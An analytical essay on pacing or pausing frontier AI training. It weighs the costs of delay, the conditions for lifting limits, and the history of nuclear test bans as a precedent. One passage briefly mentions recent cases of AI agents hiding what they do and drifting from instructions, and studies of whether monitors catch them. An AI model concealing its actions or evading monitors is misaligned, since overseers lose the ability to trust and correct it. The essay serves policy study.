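In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models show the behaviour that worries researchers, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

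The same argument can count against a long pause. If the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers about those of 2026, today's may be too simple to teach them about those of 2029. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They conclude that nobody should build such systems yet, but if they are right, studying weaker models may never reveal those problems.

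How much a pause helps depends on which problems are already visible. Researchers can now study how agents hide what they do, how groups of agents drift from their instructions, and whether monitors catch them, since all of that happened in July. They probably can't study how a system behaves once it understands its own training better than they do. The first year or two of a freeze would probably be the most productive, and a tenth year on the same models much less so. A cap that rose slowly would give researchers new models to examine.

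Some work would benefit from more time even if models never changed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reprints a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies ask the American government to help develop tools for pacing AI development. They want the option to slow development so there is time to deal with new risks, build security measures and strengthen oversight, but they don't ask for a slowdown yet. Amodei says society needs time to debate how people should use the technology, and Finke suggests that each country prepare plans for job losses and for disruption of international relations.

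A limit that gained only seven months would not give enough time to replace old hospital systems or develop a vaccine, but it would help with tasks that take weeks, such as the security repairs Anthropic made during its six-week delay.

### What waiting costs

Delay also postpones whatever good the next models would do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would give up useful AI and America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian rule, although they think the present course creates more.

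Many of AI's benefits don't depend on better models, because businesses and scientists have not yet made full use of the existing ones. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports a view that AI frozen at today's abilities would still change the world about as much as the internet did, over 20 years. A freeze would therefore hold back only the benefits that need stronger models, which may include cures for the hardest diseases.

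Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without it. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his cases, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

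A much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows why the length of a delay matters. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, then a year's delay is about as bad for people now alive as a rise of 0.75 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies. By this measure, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 0.75 points for each year it lasts. A two-year limit that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would be worthwhile, because the 5-point reduction is larger than the 1.5 points needed to justify two years. A tenth year that cut the risk by another 0.2 points would not be.

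People who also care about future generations would accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from living. Someone who doubts that AI will soon end most deaths would expect waiting to lose fewer lives. The calculation assumes that delay reduces the risk, but a limit that bound only careful companies could increase it if less careful developers then reached the dangerous level of capability first.

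### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei wants to slow progress but not stop it. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. But earlier in 2026, his company floated "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause development so that society could catch up, according to Scientific American.

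In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. Such a pause would largely remove the fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, so his remaining reasons not to pause would be AI's benefits and his confidence in safety. Bostrom's calculation bears on the benefits, and thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain his confidence.

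Häggström wants a full stop. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. Slowing to 50 doesn't remove the danger, and he now thinks Amodei's actual proposals amount to slowing to 85. The comparison is strongest if one mistake would be fatal and nobody can see it coming, and weaker if researchers can learn from smaller failures on the way, as they did in July.

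thezvi also supports a position that Scott Alexander named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". thezvi's post *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* describes it as the view that companies worried about alignment should stop at once, employees who share the worry should quit, and a worried country should restrict AI even if others don't. Alexander also prefers a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He argues that if the most careful people have left, the remaining companies will be less likely to get alignment right. thezvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and adds that his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they seem.

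If a single company stops frontier training, that gains little time directly, because its closest rivals are only months behind. The main value of stopping would have to come from persuading others to stop too. Nobody knows how often that would work, and a company can't easily test it, since it would probably lose its place at the frontier by trying.

Plan A would slow AI development without stopping it. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that going too fast could lead to misaligned AI or social upheaval. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* suggests that Larsen and his coauthors also expect any slowdown treaty to fall apart eventually, so they want to slow down only as much as alignment research needs to get ahead. They put the chance that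 anything like their plan happens at 5% to 20%, and even if it did, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### When to loosen the limit

Governments would also need to agree on when to start and relax limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* describes a deal in which the United States and China set a red line that would start a pause, and green lines for the safeguards they would need to see before winding it down. Measuring the speed of AI progress could help them tell when the red line had been crossed. In tests on artificial data, Epoch could detect a doubling in that speed within two to three months.

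Green lines, the conditions for lifting a limit, are harder to set. Finke gives the most weight to how well a condition captures the real risk, and also considers whether every party can check it, how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed end date is easy to check, but the risk may be no lower when it arrives. A period without serious incidents is only weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

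Progress in safety research and in society's defences would be the best guide to the risk, but it is hard to measure. One possible test is to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful output. In the study Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on ten test cases, and none succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. So a test that a model passes under controlled conditions can be too easy to serve as a green line.

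Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Leaving the conditions until later makes the agreement easier to sign now, and governments could learn in the meantime how the restrictions affect safety research.

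A fixed cap on training compute would loosen while the members deliberated, unless they kept lowering it. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after five years would be equivalent to one using 243 times as much compute today. The new organisation would therefore need the power to adjust the cap from the first year, well before it had agreed on any conditions.

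Governments could add a condition that Finke doesn't list, and raise the cap only after public models have been at the capped level for, say, a year. They could then see what happens when anyone can use that ability, and whether hospitals, software companies and police forces can cope. This would not reveal dangers that appear only in stronger models, and it could cause real harm in biology, where one successful attack might be too many.

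Finke would let a government leave the agreement early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that had been far behind but has now obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started to build a data centre. The signatories should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest large data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

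This reasoning suits a high cap better than a low one. An outsider would need no new data centre for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, since about 100 H100s, worth roughly $3 million, could finish it in four months. Under a cap that low, the useful warning sign would be a country gathering thousands of chips, which inspectors who tracked chips worldwide might see long before training began. The notice period could then be longer. A longer period would also matter for the other signatories, because they would probably start preparing as soon as one of them gave notice, and after several years of overhang they could all begin very large training runs on the day the period ended.

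## Nuclear test bans as limits on better weapons

Nuclear test bans are the closest precedent for a limit on frontier training. They let states keep the weapons they had but tried to stop them from developing better ones. Specialists call this qualitative arms control. Other arms control agreements limit how many weapons a state may hold, or which states may hold them.

Countries can build simple nuclear weapons without testing them. The type of uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had never been tested, and South Africa later built six lighter ones without a nuclear test, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). The panel that wrote it included three former directors of American weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear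 Test Ban*.

More advanced weapons do need testing. A boosted bomb uses a little fusion fuel to get more energy out of the same uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off a second, much larger stage. Both give far more destructive power for their weight, which matters for putting them on missiles. But each stage works only if the one before it worked well enough, so engineers can't be sure the whole weapon will work even after checking every part separately. A test ban could therefore keep the most powerful weapons in few hands even after many countries had learned to build a simple one.

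### The test that Vannevar Bush wanted to postpone

In 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein (1989) describe how scientists argued over whether the weapon was feasible and moral. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi suggested seeking something close to a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, and developing the bomb only if that failed. An essay in the New York Review of Books calls this the neglected alternative, because both supporters and opponents of the bomb ignored it.

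The idea returned in 1952, when J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired a State Department panel on disarmament. Vannevar Bush, a panel member who had organised American science during the war, suggested offering the Soviet Union a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Soviet leaders always refused inspections, but these explosions would be too large to hide, according to *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*. The panel also wanted to postpone the first American test, called Mike.

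Truman's administration never made the offer, and the United States exploded Mike on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

Oppenheimer and Bush had also worried that Soviet scientists would learn from Mike's fallout. Research republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) suggests that the debris may well have revealed the key idea behind the design. British scientists learned that idea from debris that the Americans had shared with them from a 1955 Soviet test.

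Another essay in the New York Review of Books argues that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity for workable arms control, because neither asked the other about an alternative. Stalin might well have refused. He might also have signed and let his scientists keep designing, but without a test they could not have had much confidence in the result. The United States already had many more fission bombs than the Soviet Union, so asking would probably have carried little risk.

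### Four limits between 1958 and 1996

By the mid-1950s, people around the world feared fallout from nuclear tests. A 2001 study by American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, but his administration was divided. He also thought the United States could accept a ban. In August 1956 he said the physicist Isidor Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones, according to the notes for chapter nineteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

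On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while diplomats negotiated, according to a history written for the US Department of Energy (Ogle 1985). Britain and the Soviet Union stopped too. This moratorium covered every kind of test, but it had no treaty or inspectors. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Within two months the Soviet Union had set off the largest bomb in history, so its scientists had clearly kept working on weapons during the moratorium.

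After the moratorium began, American designers discovered that some weapons already in production might not be safe in an accident. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that Eisenhower let the laboratories run 46 tiny experiments in secret and ruled that they did not count as weapon tests. The largest released less nuclear energy than a hundredth of a pound of explosive. Soviet scientists ran similar experiments in 1960 and 1961, but used them to learn how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure, which helped them develop weapons.

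In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did a lot to reduce fallout but much less to slow weapons design, because all three moved their tests underground. France and China did not sign. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, and France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

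In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT), more than 11 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Academy of Sciences estimates that states test new types of thermonuclear weapon at yields above 20 kilotons, so designers could still test new types under the limit. The treaty stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, and did not take effect until 1990.

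The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Its preamble states the aim of constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons. The treaty still isn't in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

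### What a state gains from tests of each size

A ban on all tests restricts a state only as far as others can detect its explosions. The main tool is the network of earthquake sensors set up under the 1996 treaty. In stable hard rock, the National Research Council relates an underground explosion to its signal by

seismic magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 90-ton explosion has a seismic magnitude of about 3.4. In 2007, the monitoring network's main stations had a 90% chance of detecting a signal that strong in Asia, Europe and North Africa.

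A cheater could muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton explosion in a salt cavity, and from a distance it looked like 5.4 tons. Larger explosions are harder to muffle, partly because they need bigger and deeper cavities. The National Research Council concluded that in most of the northern hemisphere, even a fully muffled test would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10%.

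That chance applies to each test, and designers usually need several. Someone with a 90% chance of hiding one test has a 73% chance of hiding three and a 35% chance of hiding ten. The National Research Council estimated what tests of different sizes would add:

| Size of test | Can a state hide it? | What a state with few past tests gains | What a state with many past tests gains |
|---|---|---|---|
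| No nuclear explosion (legal) | No need | Simple, heavy fission bombs | Upkeep of proven designs |
| Under 1 ton | Probably | Practice with weapons physics | Safety checks and some simple designs |
| 1 to 100 tons | In some places | Safety checks and simple designs | Weapons far below a kiloton |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Only with muffling, if at all | Better fission bombs | Compact weapons of up to a kiloton |
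| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely | A start on boosted bombs | Small boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 10 kilotons | No | Full boosted and thermonuclear weapons, eventually | New types of strategic weapon |

A state could hide some nuclear tests, but these would mostly give it weapons it could almost build anyway, and it can't hide the tests it needs for a hydrogen bomb. This is the best technical argument for the ban, and it holds even if some violations go undetected.

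It is less clear what counts as a test, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion in technical terms. American scientists used the term "hydronuclear" for experiments that released energy equivalent to up to 2 kilograms of TNT, while Russian scientists used it for up to 100 kilograms. The US State Department says that all parties understood the ban to cover any nuclear yield. But the National Research Council notes that nobody can rule out tiny tests in Russia or China without visiting their test sites.

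### Who the bans slowed

The bans seem to have been most effective at restraining states that had done few tests. The National Academy of Sciences expected that if every country obeyed a ban, boosted and thermonuclear weapons would stay with the few countries that had them, unless one of those countries passed on a weapon or a precise design. India and Pakistan, which never signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, claim six tests each and have not tested since 1998. North Korea tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017 and called the last a hydrogen bomb. Other governments easily detected those explosions, but detection did not stop North Korea from testing.

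The bans also limited what experienced states could do. France ran a last series of tests in 1995, just before it signed. Its government later wrote that nobody could guarantee exact copies of its old warheads without testing, so it would build replacements to a sturdier design that the 1995 tests had validated. The National Research Council judged Russia and China unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapon without several tests of more than a kiloton.

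It is hard to say how much of this is due to the bans. The United States studied some advanced designs while it was still testing and dropped them, mainly because the military didn't need them. A country also needs uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and the National Research Council considers the difficulty of getting them at least as great a barrier as the limits on testing.

The test bans did little to limit the number of warheads or the development of missiles. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for two decades after the 1963 ban. China has replaced old missiles in fixed positions with mobile ones that are harder to destroy, and the National Academy of Sciences thought China could greatly enlarge its forces with warheads it had already tested. Russia built new missiles and submarines.

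Computers replaced some of the tests. Americans designed much of their present arsenal on machines that performed about ten million operations a second, while an ordinary personal computer in 2000 performed a billion. The United States now maintains its weapons using simulations, X-ray images of mock explosions and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. By 2012 this was working better than the 2002 panel had expected, according to the National Research Council. But the simulations draw on data from over 1,000 American tests, about as many as Russia, France, Britain and China have carried out combined. Scientists can use them to adjust a tested weapon with confidence, but would be less confident in a design very different from anything they have exploded.

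### American talk of testing since October 2025

In October 2025, President Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and routinely does so without exploding them. Some people took the order to mean explosions, and others missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the secretary of defence did not settle the matter.

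Experts told Defense News that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up (Losey, *Experts*, 2025). The National Academy of Sciences made the same argument in 2002. American designs were already mature, so the other nuclear states would probably gain more from each new test.

A year after Trump's order, the United States was still working on detecting other countries' tests. It set off conventional explosives in a large cavity about 300 metres under Nevada to imitate a muffled nuclear explosion and get better at spotting the kind of secret test that China is alleged to be conducting (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Washington had still not clearly said whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to a Turkish newspaper report on the experiment (Türkiye Gazetesi,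 *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

By late 1952, both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested fission bombs. Vannevar Bush's proposed ban on hydrogen bomb tests would not have eliminated those weapons, just as limits on training would not withdraw GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The ban would still have been worth having, because a hydrogen bomb can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. So the spread of a basic technology is a poor reason to give up on limiting the next step.

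The nuclear powers were slow to accept such limits, though. They turned the idea down in 1952, when the next step was largest, and signed a complete ban in 1996, after the United States had run over 1,000 tests and had little left to learn. Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like nuclear weapons in 1952, because capability is still rising fast and leading companies expect a lot from their next models. They would give up much more by stopping than the nuclear powers did in 1996, so they would have more reason to cheat or refuse.

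In some ways, an AI limit is easier to undermine than a test ban. When China developed a hydrogen bomb outside the 1963 treaty, one more country had the weapon. China still had to produce the material for every bomb, and so would any other country that wanted one. If Zhipu trained a stronger model outside an AI agreement and published the weights, anyone with enough chips could run it within days. A test ban could therefore do some good without France and China, but an AI limit needs the developers of open-weight models to take part.

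Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. Bush could do without inspectors because a test explosion would reveal a cheater, whereas a training run produces no such signal. Outsiders can often find a large data centre, but they can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. An AI agreement would therefore need the inspections that Soviet leaders refused, or something close to them. A cheater might also need less luck, because a weapons designer has to hide a series of tests, while a company that hid one successful training run would have a model it could copy thousands of times.

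Simulation helped weapons designers get more out of the work that test bans allow, and algorithmic progress would help AI developers get more out of the training that a cap on computation allows. But a simulation only predicts how a warhead will perform, and a cautious general won't rely on that prediction, whereas a developer who trains a better model under the cap can run it immediately and see what it does. Better methods would therefore weaken a training cap faster than simulation has weakened the test ban. The exception is a method that helps only in very large runs, because developers couldn't test it under the cap.

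The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests agreed in 1974 resembles a training cap set just above today's largest run. Such a weak limit may be useful as a first agreement, but the comprehensive test ban came 22 years later, and AI developers could train many generations of models in that time.

Exempting safety work from a test ban can leave room for weapons development, even when the experiments are tiny. Eisenhower's 46 experiments solved a safety problem, but Soviet scientists used the same kind of experiment to develop weapons. Soviet and American experts also disagreed about how large such an experiment could be. An AI agreement that exempted safety research would likewise leave room for work that makes models more capable, and the nuclear disagreement is a good reason to define the exempted work in the agreement.

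Under the test bans, states kept building warheads of proven designs and found better ways to deliver them, and they needed separate treaties to limit the number of weapons. Limits on frontier AI training would likewise not restrict how much AI is in use, so governments would need separate rules for that.

One purpose of the test ban was to persuade other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons while five kept them. The National Academy of Sciences describes the test ban as a litmus test of whether those five were keeping their side of the bargain, and in 1995 the treaty's members linked the ban to their decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. AI leaders who asked Moonshot or Zhipu to stop publishing their best models would face a similar demand to limit themselves. Those companies and the Chinese government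 would have little reason to accept limits on releases while American companies kept training stronger private models.
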